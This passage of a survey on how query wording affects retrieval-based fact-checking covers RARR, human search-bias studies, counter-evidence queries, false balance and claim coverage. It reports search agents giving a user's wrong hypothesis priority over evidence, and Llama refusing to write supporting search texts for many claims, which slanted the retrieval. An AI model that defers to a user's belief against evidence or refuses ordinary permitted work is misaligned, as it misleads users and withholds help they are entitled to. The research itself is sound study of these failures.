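Gao and colleagues then excluded Wikipedia from the search results, and scores fell more when the queries were sentences than when they were generated questions. On Natural Questions, the score fell from 67.8 to 60.3 with sentences and from 68.1 to 64.3 with questions. On StrategyQA, it fell from 61.2 to 56.7 with sentences and from 60.0 to 57.6 with questions. They attribute the larger drop to PaLM's drafts, which often read like Wikipedia. A sentence works better as a query when the web contains a similar sentence than when the same fact appears only in other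 words. Of the gaps between questions and sentences, only the four-point gap on Natural Questions without Wikipedia is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

The choice of search engine mattered much less. Replacing Google with Bing changed the results by under 1%.

### Why the score can reward the worse query

Every method starts from the same drafts, so any difference in attribution scores before editing comes from the evidence. The combined score hides this difference. On StrategyQA, the unedited drafts scored 43.7 against evidence found with sentences and 37.6 against evidence found with questions. The sentence queries retrieved pages that agreed more with the drafts' claims.

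Using sentences as search queries gave the system less reason to edit than using questions did. With sentences, it changed about 3% of the text on Natural Questions and 1% on StrategyQA, compared with about 10% on both with questions. Editing raised attribution by 3.0 points on Natural Questions and 0.6 points on StrategyQA with sentences, compared with 9.3 and 7.5 points with questions.

The combined score can be higher for a query that leaves an error in place. Suppose a draft contains an error, and a sentence query finds a page that repeats it. The page fully supports the draft, so no edit is needed, and attribution, preservation and the combined score are all 100. Now suppose a neutral question finds an accurate page instead, and correcting the draft changes a tenth of its characters. Attribution is still 100, but preservation falls to 90 and the combined score to 94.7.

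Gao and colleagues score a sentence's attribution using only the snippet that best supports it, so a sentence counts as attributed if any source supports it, even when another source contradicts it. They call this definition "permissive" and suggest that some uses would need a stricter one, requiring a supporting source and no contradicting one.

The RARR paper's example is the draft sentence "Georgia is called the Peach State, but California actually produces the most peaches." When the query was the sentence itself, RARR found an article that also put California first. When the query was the generated question, "Which state produces the most peaches?", it found a newer article reporting that South Carolina had replaced California. RARR then had to change the draft, which lowered RARR's score.

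The researchers use this example to show that sentence queries can encourage confirmation bias, and the question is certainly the fairer query. It uncovered a disagreement between sources that the sentence query had missed. But California grows several times as many peaches as South Carolina, so the newer article was almost certainly wrong and the draft was right. RARR treated the snippet as correct and turned a true statement into a false one. A checker that finds such a conflict should look for a better source, in this case official crop statistics, before changing the draft.

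The researchers also tested whether RARR's edits made the drafts more useful. They had PaLM extract a short answer from each Natural Questions passage, and the edits improved the accuracy of those answers by roughly 5%. On StrategyQA, accuracy fell slightly, perhaps partly because of misleading snippets. In another draft, RARR changed a television series' channel from NBC, where it had aired, to MeTV, which only showed the reruns.

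### Yes/no and loaded queries

RARR's prompt contains 13 example queries. Most are open questions, such as "Who produced the song 'Time of My Life'?" One, "Does your nose switch between nostrils?", is a yes/no question. Two others assume that part of the draft is true. "Why does your nostril switch?" assumes that nostrils switch, and "Why was Kelvin Hopins suspended from Labor Party?" assumes that he was suspended. The latter is the only query for its draft, even though the draft could be wrong about both the suspension and the reason for it.

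Yes/no questions are risky to put to a model, but the form matters much less in a search because a search engine has no tendency to say yes. "Did Marie Curie win the 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics?" and "Marie Curie 1911 Nobel Prize Physics" share all their important words, so sparse retrieval will treat them almost alike. Both have the same problem, which is that they include "Physics", the detail being tested.

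A false presupposition in a query does less damage if accurate pages on the subject exist. Searching for "What work earned Marie Curie the 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics?" will probably bring up her biography, which says the prize was in chemistry, even if it doesn't mention the mistake. The danger is greater when there are pages that repeat the false presupposition, as with a conspiracy theory or a widely copied rumour.

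In RARR, the query's wording also affects the agreement check, which compares the draft and the snippet only on the point that the query raises. Suppose the yes/no query about nostrils finds an article that mentions the two-hour cycle. Both texts imply that the nose switches, so the check may report agreement and leave the draft's figure of 45 minutes unchanged. A system could avoid this by searching with the query but comparing the snippet with the full claim.

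A question's wording can also sway the model that reads the evidence. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) tested health questions worded to agree with the truth, contradict it or stay neutral. Across its models and datasets, answers were correct most often with the agreeing wording and least often with the contradicting wording. Loaded wording often outweighed helpful documents.

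### People who search in the direction of their beliefs

In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) separated the effect of the search results from the effect of the query's wording. Their 21 studies had 9,906 participants in total and mostly covered topics people have opinions about, such as nuclear energy and the health effects of caffeine.

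In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics and wrote a search term for each, and an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated which way the terms leaned. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned one way. The lean matched the person's prior belief, but only weakly, with correlations from 0.13 to 0.24. Another 713 people each picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure of, and the correlation between lean and prior belief was 0.34. Only 8% of this second group said they had chosen their term to confirm what they believed.

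To test the effect of such terms, the researchers randomly assigned 1,658 people across six studies to google one of two opposite terms, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad", and then give their opinion. On every topic, the two groups' opinions differed in the direction of their assigned terms, by between 0.29 standard deviations (crime rates) and 1.39 (nuclear energy). In the caffeine study, a third group searched for both benefits and risks. Its average rating on a seven-point scale was 4.43, compared with 5.06 for the benefits group and 3.51 for the risks group.

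The gap in beliefs in the main study came from the pages Google returned, not from any direct influence of the search terms. When the researchers gave 251 people one of the three caffeine terms but secretly showed all of them the results for the balanced term, beliefs didn't differ between the groups.

When a group of Dutch students were given a real choice between energy drinks, 52% of those who had searched for the benefits of caffeine chose a caffeinated drink over a decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks. Answers from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) also moved opinions on gas prices, crime and nuclear energy by about half a standard deviation, even though the answers mentioned the opposing view.

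Asking people to correct for the problem had limited success. Having them run a second search of their own didn't weaken the link between their beliefs before and after. Asking them to imagine the results of the opposite search before they began roughly halved the gap between the benefits and risks groups, from 1.67 points to 0.87. Changing the search results worked better. In one study, the researchers alternated results for each person's own term with results for "caffeine health risks and benefits". This shifted participants' average belief, and participants rated the mixed results as just as useful and relevant.

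These studies measured changes in opinion, not accuracy. The question of whether nuclear energy is good has no single right answer, and a person who moves towards the middle isn't necessarily better informed. Leung and Urminsky also point out that broadening a search may not help with a specific fact, such as the opening hours of the Eiffel Tower, and that it can expose some people to more misinformation. But the random assignment isolated a mechanism that also applies to fact-checking. Searches that use opposite terms on the same topic return different pages, and readers tend to shift their opinions towards what those pages say.

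### Searching with a false story's own words

Judging news articles is closer to checking a claim, because fact-checkers can label the articles true or false. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) encouraged people to search online before judging recent articles. In four experiments, searching raised the share of people who rated a false article as true by 5.7 to 7.1 percentage points, or about a fifth. In one experiment, 17.6% of those who had correctly rated an article as false changed their answer to "true" after searching, compared with 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed an article and changed their answer to "false".

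Aslett and colleagues suggest that these searches fell into "data voids", topics on which a search engine has little reliable material to return. Publishers of false stories often use distinctive phrases and copy one another, so a query containing such a phrase returns more false stories. Scientific American's *How Search Engines Boost Misinformation* cites a headline from the study that warned of an "engineered famine", a term particular to low-quality news sources. It also reports that about one in ten searches contained the headline or web address of a misleading article, and that over half of those brought up more misinformation.

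In *Query Smarter, Trust Better?*, Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 765 of the queries Aslett and colleagues had collected. People who ended up believing the false article had used more words from its headline. Their results also came from less credible sites, averaging 82.9 on the rating company NewsGuard's scale, compared with 87.3 for people who recognised the article as false. In a new study with 200 people, queries that overlapped more with the headline again tended to return lower-quality results (correlation −0.26).

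These are only correlations. People who already find a story convincing may be more likely to copy its headline, and some stories have few good pages about them, whatever the query. When the researchers advised one group to search in their own words, 55% recognised the article as false, compared with 60% of a group given no advice. Each group had about 40 people, so the difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the advice helped.

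### Three search texts for the same claims

*(Fact) Check Your Bias* (Bakke and Heggelund, 2025) reports the most direct test of slanted searching by an automated checker. Bakke and Heggelund used HerO, a fact-checking system that has a model write an imaginary fact-checking article about a claim, then searches for real documents that resemble the article rather than the claim itself. They ran it on 500 claims with Llama 3.1 8B, and asked for articles that supported the claim, refuted it or gave a balanced view.

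One claim was that Sean Connery had written to Steve Jobs to refuse a part in an Apple commercial. The supporting article cited a biography of Jobs as evidence that Apple had approached Connery, while the refuting article called the story a myth. Both articles were invented, but each supplied different search terms.

The slant changed the evidence considerably. The overlap between two sets of documents (shared documents divided by all documents in either set) was 0.42 for supporting and refuting articles and 0.56 for refuting and balanced ones. Bakke and Heggelund describe about half the documents as unique to each slant. But if the sets were the same size, an overlap of 0.42 would mean that about 59% of the documents in each set also appeared in the other.

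The verdicts changed little. Supporting articles raised the share of "supported" verdicts from 28.4% to 32.4%, while refuting and balanced articles changed no category by more than 0.8 percentage points. These are totals, so individual verdicts that changed in opposite directions could cancel out. HerO's overall score, which depends on both its evidence and its verdicts, was 0.522 with balanced articles, 0.49 with refuting ones and 0.48 with supporting ones. This ordering suggests that neutral searching works better, but the differences are small for 500 claims.

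This result looks better than those of the experiments on people, but HerO worked under easier conditions. It searched a prepared collection that included material from fact-checking sites, where even searching with a slanted text may turn up a refutation. It also retrieved up to 5,000 documents before ranking them, whereas someone using Google sees about ten results. A checker that reads only the top snippet for each query, as RARR does, has less protection against a slanted search.

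The supporting condition wasn't fully slanted either, because Llama refused to write at least one supporting article for 94 of the 500 claims, including the claim that 5G causes COVID-19. It refused to write a refuting article for only two. A system that uses a model to write its search texts can therefore acquire an unintended slant.

### Keeping the subject while dropping the doubtful value

The query "Marie Curie Nobel Prize 1911" keeps the person, the prize and the year but omits the field, so it can return pages about the 1911 prize whichever field they mention. If the year is also in doubt, "Marie Curie Nobel Prizes" is safer, although it will also return pages that discuss only the 1903 prize.

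Dropping too much detail makes a query vague. Gao and colleagues tried RARR on summaries of news stories, many of them about people who aren't widely known. A question about where someone lives that gives only a common name can return results about a different person with the same name. On these summaries, the attribution score fell from 18.3 to 16.9 after editing. Adding an undisputed detail, such as the town or the event in the story, would narrow the search without repeating the doubtful part of the claim.

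Some systems rewrite queries automatically. Leung and Urminsky noticed that Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing changed "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons", but it didn't do this consistently, and their caffeine experiment still produced a gap. *Masking or Mitigating?* (2026) tested several methods of rewriting or expanding queries for dense retrievers and found that they reduced the preference for literal matches by 39% on average. Methods that have a model write an imaginary document to search with can bring back a related problem, because the model tends to repeat the query's terms.

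Even a well-worded query can miss evidence that doesn't resemble the claim. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a claim that takes three passages to check, one of which shares no content word with the claim except a country's name. A search based on the claim may not find that passage, and the checker may need to read the other two first to work out what to search for.

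## Searching for evidence against the claim

A neutral query leaves out the doubtful part of a claim, so pages that support or contradict the claim can match it. A counter-evidence query describes what a page contradicting the claim would contain. For the claim that taking vitamin C every day prevents colds, "vitamin C daily colds trial results" is a neutral query, and "vitamin C daily no reduction in colds" is a counter-evidence query.

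Searching for counter-evidence differs from instructing a model to argue the opposite case, such as "Write an article refuting the claim that vitamin C prevents colds." A search can return nothing useful, and that result is informative. A fluent model can write the article whether the claim is true or false, so the article's existence is no evidence either way, though it may suggest what to look up.

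When a claim has one doubtful value, such as the field of Marie Curie's 1911 prize, a neutral query that leaves out that value is often enough to find counter-evidence. The choice of query matters more when a claim has no single value to leave out, such as a claim that one thing causes or prevents another.

### The argument and its premises

The case for searching against a claim depends on five premises:

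1. If the claim is false, there is evidence against it that a search could find.
2. A query that asks for counter-evidence retrieves more of it.
3. A checker that starts from the claim would otherwise miss it.
4. Once the checker has the counter-evidence, it reads it and gives it the right weight.
5. The extra search doesn't make the checker doubt too many true claims.

### False claims that nothing contradicts

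The first premise often fails for rumours. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, examined how professionals at PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted 100 misleading claims. They set aside 25 that involved things like manipulated images or scam websites. The fact-checkers had evidence that contradicted the claim itself for only 20 of the other 75. They refuted the reasoning behind the claim in 35 cases, traced it to an unreliable source such as a satirical article in 14, and rejected it because no trustworthy evidence supported it in five. In the one remaining case, they relied on expert statements.

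One of these rumours was that half a million sharks could be killed to make COVID-19 vaccines. Before fact-checkers examined it, nobody had reason to publish a statement that vaccine production would not kill sharks. The fact-checkers refuted it by showing it relied on the false assumption that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

Fact-checkers choose claims that are prominent and potentially harmful, so these proportions probably don't apply to ordinary drafts. If a draft gets a date or a drug dose wrong, reliable pages often give the right one. But drafts also contain claims that resemble the shark rumour. If a draft cites an invented paper, for example, no web page is likely to state that the paper doesn't exist.

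For such claims, searching for supporting evidence is the better test. If vaccine makers were about to kill half a million sharks, credible news outlets would probably have reported it, so the lack of any report counts against the claim. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence when the claim concerns an obscure person whom few people would have written about anyway.

### Search engines that ignore "against"

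Retrieval systems are much worse than people at telling articles that dispute the benefits of vitamin C from articles that praise them. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) gave three dense retrievers a claim preceded by an instruction to find arguments that supported or attacked it. Of the arguments retrieved by the largest model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% were on the right topic but took the wrong side. If both sides were equally common, a retriever that ignored the instruction would get about half wrong. Adding a second model to reorder the results reduced the error only to 38.5%.

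Further training on opposing arguments cut Qwen's error to 2%, but the model then became less sensitive to the topic. On a different set of arguments, the share of results that took the requested side but addressed the wrong claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. Sparacino and colleagues found that more varied training data could reduce this side effect in models that were powerful enough.

Adding "not" to a query is unreliable too. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated and extended a test that uses pairs of documents differing only in a negation, such as one saying a box is locked and one saying it is unlocked. Each document has its own query, and a system passes if it ranks the right document first for both queries, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. Most systems in the original test did no better than chance. Among the newer systems, language models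 that reorder a whole list of results did best, though still worse than people.

A query meant to find evidence against a claim should use words that a contradicting page would contain. If the draft says Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics, "Marie Curie 1911 Nobel Prize Chemistry" can match such a page, whereas "Marie Curie 1911 Nobel Prize not Physics" may return much the same results as the query without "not". However, naming an alternative answer in the query favours pages that give that answer, whether or not it is right.

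### Searching with a negated claim

In *Contradiction to Consensus*, Biswas and Uzuner (2026) tested a system that searches Wikipedia, Google and PubMed (a database of medical research) twice, once with the claim and once with a negated version written by a Mistral model. It picks the sentences closest in meaning to each version, discards any that both searches found, and ranks the rest by similarity to the original claim. A language model then gives a verdict based on the top-ranked sentences.

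They compared this with searching for the original claim alone, using five language models and four sets of claims. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged across the five models.

| Claims | Google | PubMed | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact (science) | +2.0 | +1.6 | −0.4 |
| AVeriTeC (claims examined by fact-checkers) | +2.6 | +1.3 | −1.0 |
| LIAR (politics) | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.6 |
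| PubHealth (health) | +1.4 | +1.2 | +1.2 |

The Wikipedia average for SciFact omits Llama 70B because its published scores with the negated claim are identical to its AVeriTeC scores, presumably through a copying error. Accuracy rose in 44 of the other 59 combinations of model, source and claim set. The biggest gain, from 55.0% to 60.7%, was for Llama 70B with Google on SciFact.

These gains are mostly small, and it's doubtful that they come from counter-evidence. Biswas and Uzuner give two examples of their negations, and neither is one:

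| Original claim | Generated "negation" | Actual negation |
|---|---|---|
| "A deficiency of vitamin B12 increases homocysteine" | "A surplus of vitamin B12 decreases homocysteine" | A deficiency of vitamin B12 does not increase homocysteine |
| "5% of perinatal mortality is due to low birth weight" | "95% of perinatal mortality is not due to low birth weight" | The share of perinatal mortality due to low birth weight is not 5% |

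A claim and its negation can't both be true. But a deficiency of B12 could raise homocysteine, an amino acid in the blood, whether a surplus lowered it or had no effect, so evidence about a surplus doesn't settle a claim about a deficiency. Saying that 95% of a group of deaths are not due to low birth weight only restates the claim that 5% are, so a page that supports one statement supports the other.

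The improvement may simply come from searching twice with different words. The experiment did not test this by comparing the negated claim with a paraphrase of the original as the second query. The final ranking also undermines the system's purpose by favouring sentences that resemble the original claim. For the claim about perinatal mortality, an open question such as "What share of perinatal deaths is due to low birth weight?" would be a more direct way to find a conflicting figure.

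### Agents that start from a wrong hypothesis

The third and fourth premises concern what a checker does during a search. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested both premises with agents, meaning models that write their own queries and choose which results to open. Xiao and Yu used a program to create 200 small collections of documents about fictional people and events, so that the agents could not answer from memory.

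One question was "Who was the author of the Tannerholt Meridian Tables?" Each collection had three short documents supporting the right answer (in this case Dagny Vantiel), three supporting a wrong one (Maren Corvane), and some unrelated documents. The evidence for the right answer came from first-hand records of the time, and the evidence for the wrong one came from later records. An agent could make eight tool calls. Each call either ran a search, which returned up to three results, or opened one document.

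The researchers asked each question in four ways:

- with no hypothesis
- with a wrong hypothesis from the user ("I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?")
- with a correct hypothesis from the user, in the same words
- with an instruction to state an initial hypothesis before searching

They tested ten models but excluded Claude Fable 5 from this comparison because it returned too many empty responses. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the wrong hypothesis reduced accuracy, the share of trials in which counter-evidence appeared in the search results, and the share in which the agent opened it. A negative number is an increase. The last column shows how often the agent still gave the wrong answer in wrong-hypothesis trials where it opened counter-evidence.

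| Model | Loss of accuracy | Drop in retrieval | Drop in opening | Wrong answer after opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0% |
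| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 0% |

The wrong hypothesis had no detectable effect on the accuracy of Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. In the other six models, it reduced accuracy at different points.

The two GPT models mostly failed to retrieve the counter-evidence. It appeared in Luna's results in 76% of trials without a hypothesis, but in 20.5% of trials with a wrong hypothesis. The share of Luna's queries that contained the wrong candidate's name rose from 14% to 79%. The search engine matched keywords, so including the name in a query was enough to bring up documents that supported that candidate. The results don't show whether Luna was looking for confirmation or just repeating the user's words. Leaving the name out of the query would help in either case.

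Qwen3-Next usually retrieved the counter-evidence but often didn't open it. When its search results included such a document, it opened one in 77% of trials without a hypothesis and 39% of trials with a wrong hypothesis.

MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku mostly failed after opening the counter-evidence. After reading evidence for the right candidate, GLM-5 still gave the wrong candidate 1% of the time when it had no hypothesis and 25% of the time when it had a wrong hypothesis. MiniMax did so 23% of the time even without a hypothesis. These percentages are approximate because they count any incorrect answer that contains the wrong candidate's full name. The agents had to decide between sources that disagreed, and more retrieval can't help a model that misjudges the relevant documents it already has.

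A correct hypothesis from the user raised accuracy by 2.0 to 30.5 points, with the largest gain again in Luna. On these figures, telling Luna the user's guess would raise its average accuracy if more than about 59% of guesses were right. This average gain is of little use for fact-checking because fact-checking has to work when the guess is wrong.

### Checking one's own hypothesis

The agents might have accepted a wrong hypothesis because they trusted the user or tried to please them. A model checking its own draft is closer to the fourth condition, in which the agent supplied the hypothesis. The effects in that condition were smaller and less consistent. Accuracy changed by between −6.0 and +9.5 points, and only the largest gain, GLM-5's, was statistically clear.

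This doesn't rule out models being biased by their own drafts. The people and events were fictional, so an agent asked for a hypothesis before its first search had no knowledge to base one on and could hardly have guessed either candidate's name. A real draft contains a specific answer that the model found plausible. If that answer is wrong, the same false belief may also affect how the model searches and which sources it trusts. A more realistic experiment would have models answer questions about the real world and then search for evidence on the answers they got wrong.

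### Telling agents to look for counter-evidence

Xiao and Yu then repeated the trials in which the user gave a wrong hypothesis, adding one of two instructions. The first was to "explicitly search for evidence against your current leading hypothesis" before answering. The second was to open at least one source for each candidate answer the agent had seen. They tested both instructions on six models. The table gives the change, in percentage points, from the same trials without the instruction.

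| Model | Accuracy, "search against" | Opening of counter-evidence, "search against" | Accuracy, "read both sides" | Opening of counter-evidence, "read both sides" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +40.0 | +39.5 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| GLM-5 | +30.1 | +1.5 | +11.2 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +30.0 | +34.0 | +16.5 | +20.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +23.0 | +22.5 | +1.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
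| MiniMax M2.5 | −10.5 | +7.0 | −12.5 | +4.0 |

When told to search for evidence against its hypothesis, Sol regained almost exactly the accuracy it had lost to the wrong hypothesis. Luna and Qwen regained about two thirds of theirs. In all three, accuracy and the rate of opening counter-evidence rose by about the same amount, which is consistent with their having failed to find or read that evidence before. The instruction to read both sides helped them less, perhaps because an agent can follow it without looking for answers beyond those it has already found.

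GLM-5 improved by 30.1 points, more than the 21.2 it had lost. It opened hardly any more counter-evidence, so the instruction must have changed how it used the documents. MiniMax opened more counter-evidence but became less accurate, so the fourth premise fails for this model. An instruction that looks successful by the number of sources opened would have made its answers worse.

The researchers describe these tests as exploratory. An important limitation for fact-checking is that the hypothesis was wrong in every trial, which is when advice to doubt it is most likely to help. Suppose that 30% of a draft's claims are false and the instruction raises accuracy on those by 23 points, as it did for Qwen. Overall accuracy would still fall if the instruction lowered accuracy on the true claims by more than about 10 points, and the experiment doesn't measure its effect on true claims.

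The special instructions that Jhaveri and colleagues used in the number game also had uneven effects across models. Anyone adding such an instruction to a checker therefore needs to test it on the model they use, with both true and false claims.

### Search texts that argue one side

An article written to argue for or against a claim can be used as a search text, as in Bakke and Heggelund's experiment with HerO. Llama refused to write supporting articles far more often than refuting ones.

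A refusal such as "I can't assist you with that request" contains none of the claim's words, so it is useless as a search text. The 214 refusals made up 5.3% of the supporting articles, which implies that the system had about eight articles per claim and that an affected claim lost two or three of them on average. The remaining articles may be one reason why the slant changed the verdicts so little.

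The refusals matter most if they depend on the claim's subject as well as its truth. Bakke and Heggelund suspect that refusals particularly affect controversial topics. If so, a true claim on a sensitive subject could get a thorough search for evidence against it and a poor search for evidence in its favour. A checker that generates arguments for both sides should count the refusals on each side and replace the missing texts with ordinary queries.

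One of their examples shows how a slanted search can make a refuted claim look uncertain. The claim was that a US politician had been part of a company that had to pay $75 million for hospice fraud. The dataset labels it refuted because the company was sold in 2004 and the lawsuit came in 2013. HerO gave the correct verdict with refuting and balanced articles. It gave "conflicting evidence" with supporting articles and "not enough evidence" with its usual prompt, which asks for neither side. The supporting, balanced and usual versions had the same top three pieces of evidence, so the verdicts must have diverged because of evidence further down the list or a later stage.

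### When a settled matter looks disputed

A determined web search will find someone who disputes almost any claim, so searching for evidence against a true claim can lead to false balance. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence or a clear consensus favours one of them. Its example is a passage that accepts Barack Obama's statement that he was born in Hawaii but calls it "OK" for others to keep questioning it. False balance often comes from a wish to be fair. Presenting both sides works for opinions, but Obama's birthplace is a matter of fact.

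False balance would lead a fact-checker to give too many verdicts of "conflicting evidence" or "not enough evidence". *Debating Truth* (2025) describes a common definition of "conflicting evidence" that includes cases where a search finds contradictory evidence. Under a definition this broad, a fact-checker could give a true claim that verdict because of one unreliable page.

The risk is greatest when a system requires a fixed number of sources on each side. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a system that gives a model two supporting documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one. The system searches the top 20 results and continues to the 50th if it can't fill a category. They tested it on 210 controversial questions after adding accurate but one-sided documents to the collection. On a scale from −1 (all answers against) to +1 (all in favour), adding the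 most supporting documents moved the average answer to +0.37. The quota reduced this to +0.15, and the quota combined with an instruction to weigh both sides equally reduced it to +0.02. With the instruction alone, the average was +0.26.

None of the 210 questions had a widely accepted answer, so an average near zero was a reasonable aim. The same rule could do harm on a settled question. If 47 of the top 50 results supported a true claim, two disputed it and one was neutral, the model would receive two documents on each side, with no indication that the opposing ones were rare.

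The best reply to the objection is that a checker can search for both sides without giving them equal weight. It can consider whether each source draws on first-hand knowledge and addresses the exact claim, and whether several pages copy one another. A system that treats any conflicting source as a correction can make mistakes, as RARR did about peaches when it relied on a newer but wrong article.

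*CoVer* (2026) describes a system that applies part of this idea. Before accepting a verdict of "supported", the system rejects evidence that only quotes the claim, repeats a rumour, comes from a headline or the introduction to a fact-check, or concerns a different person or time. But it does not apply this check to a verdict of "refuted", and it also labels a claim "refuted" if the supporting evidence fails the check. A true claim with poor evidence would therefore count as false. A fairer system would apply the same standard to evidence on both sides and allow "not enough information" as a verdict.

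Another reply is that models may be less prone to false balance than people fear. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that none of three models moved towards false balance when users expressed scepticism about science, and that Llama used language asserting a scientific consensus almost three times as often. This is only a partial answer because the pressure came from a user's attitude, and a sceptical web page that the checker has retrieved as evidence may have more influence.

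Experiments in which models argue opposite sides of a claim are more relevant here. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system, DebateCV, in which two models debate a claim and a third gives the verdict. Without special training, the third model tended to choose neutral verdicts even when the evidence was decisive. Training it on artificial debates corrected this.

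Pavlíček and colleagues tested a more tightly controlled procedure called a Tribunal. One role proposes findings for or against the claim, and another looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications. Both must quote the evidence, and a program checks that the quotations are real. An auditor then judges what each quotation establishes without seeing which side proposed it, and a fixed rule turns the accepted findings into a verdict. If the auditor accepts none, the Tribunal abstains.

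The same evidence on 300 AVeriTeC claims went to a Tribunal, a single judge, and a judge that voted five times with the evidence in a different order each time. All three used a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters.

| Procedure | Correct verdicts out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Single judge | 186 |
| Vote of five | 196 |
| Tribunal alone | 164 |
| Single judge, replaced by the Tribunal when it reached a verdict | 195 |

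Across all the versions the researchers tried, only two of the Tribunal's 958 verdicts were "conflicting evidence", so it rarely, if ever, found disputes that weren't there. Its weakness was abstaining too often. The 9-billion-parameter version did so on 132 claims, including 63 that the single judge had got right. Using the Tribunal's verdict only when it reached one avoided most of that loss, but did no better than asking the same judge five times, which took a similar amount of compute. Because the evidence was fixed, the role that looked for counter-evidence could only reread what the judge already had. The experiment therefore tests arguing against a claim, but doesn't show how much searching for new counter-evidence would add.

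## Asking about everything in the claim that could be wrong

Suppose a checker tests the false sentence "Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics" by asking, "In which year did Marie Curie win her second Nobel Prize?" The question is open and presupposes nothing false, and a well-informed model will correctly answer 1911. But the question tests only the year, which the draft has right, so the answer would be the same if the draft had also named the right field.

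Coverage is the share of a draft's checkable content that the verification questions or queries address. It limits how many errors a check can catch, however good each question is. Suppose every false claim has four parts, exactly one of which is wrong, and each part is equally likely to be the wrong one. If a question exposes 90% of the errors in the part it asks about, questions about two of the parts will catch only 45% of the false claims. Real errors aren't spread evenly, so it makes sense to start with the parts that drafts most often get wrong, such as the numeric thresholds in the cardiology audit.

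The data behind *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* suggest that a false claim often has only one false part. The researchers split 399 complicated rumours from Twitter into 1,169 parts. About 81 rumours and about 97 parts were false, which is little more than one false part per false rumour, though another third of the parts were unverified. A checker that skips one part of a claim may therefore miss its only error.

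### What a claim states and what it implies

Besides its literal content, a claim can imply something it never states, and sometimes that implication is what misleads people.

Chen, Sriram and colleagues (2022) studied both kinds of content in *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims*. They built a dataset, ClaimDecomp, from 1,200 political claims on the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Annotators read each claim with the paragraph in which professional fact-checkers justified their rating, then wrote the yes/no questions that the paragraph answered. The answers had to be enough for someone to judge the claim.

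One Facebook post claimed that the US politician Nancy Pelosi bought Tesla shares worth $1.25 million a day before Joe Biden ordered a switch to electric vehicles across the federal government. The annotator wrote two questions about what the post stated, asking whether Pelosi made the purchase on that day and whether the order required all federal vehicles to be electric. A third question tested what the post implied: "Were the stock purchases improper insider trading?" The post doesn't mention insider trading, but suggests it by putting the two events side by side. Questions about only the post's literal statements would miss this accusation.

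In a sample of 100 claims, there were about two literal questions and one implied question per claim. The implied questions fell into four groups:

- 39% required knowledge of a specialist subject, such as the later steps of a legal process.
- 38% required background, such as the history of the events in the claim.
- 17% concerned the speaker's unstated point, as in the Tesla post.
- 7% concerned misused statistics. For a claim that no other country has as many gun deaths as the United States, the implied question is whether it also has the highest rate.

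Chen and colleagues trained T5, a Google model with 3 billion parameters, to write such questions. On 50 claims, it produced 74% of the annotators' literal questions but only 18% of the implied ones. When it also received the fact-checkers' paragraph, these figures rose to 95% and 50%. T5 therefore missed many of the questions because it lacked background knowledge, and a checker may need to read about a subject before writing questions about it. Current models have far more background knowledge than T5 had, so the 18% is mainly of historical interest. Literal content is easier to cover, and the manual inspection for *VetScore* found no omissions in 120 segments.

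Questions can cover the right points and still be poorly worded. All the ClaimDecomp questions are closed, and the one about Pelosi's purchase repeats the claim's amount and timing. A checker could instead ask an open question on the same topic, such as "What Tesla transactions did Nancy Pelosi report, and on what dates?"

A small change in wording can also leave part of a claim untested without anyone noticing. Chen and colleagues compared "Are all students in Georgia required to attend chronically failing schools?" with the same question without the word "all". A standard automatic similarity measure scored the pair 0.99 out of 1, although the first question is about every student and the second could be about only a few.

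### Enough answers for someone else to judge

Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) tested whether the questions covered each claim when they built *AVeriTeC*, a dataset of 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. One annotator read the published fact-check, wrote questions about the claim, answered them from other web pages and gave a verdict. A second annotator received only the claim, some details such as its date, and the questions and answers, and gave another verdict. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators revised the questions and tried again. If the verdicts still differed, the researchers discarded the claim.

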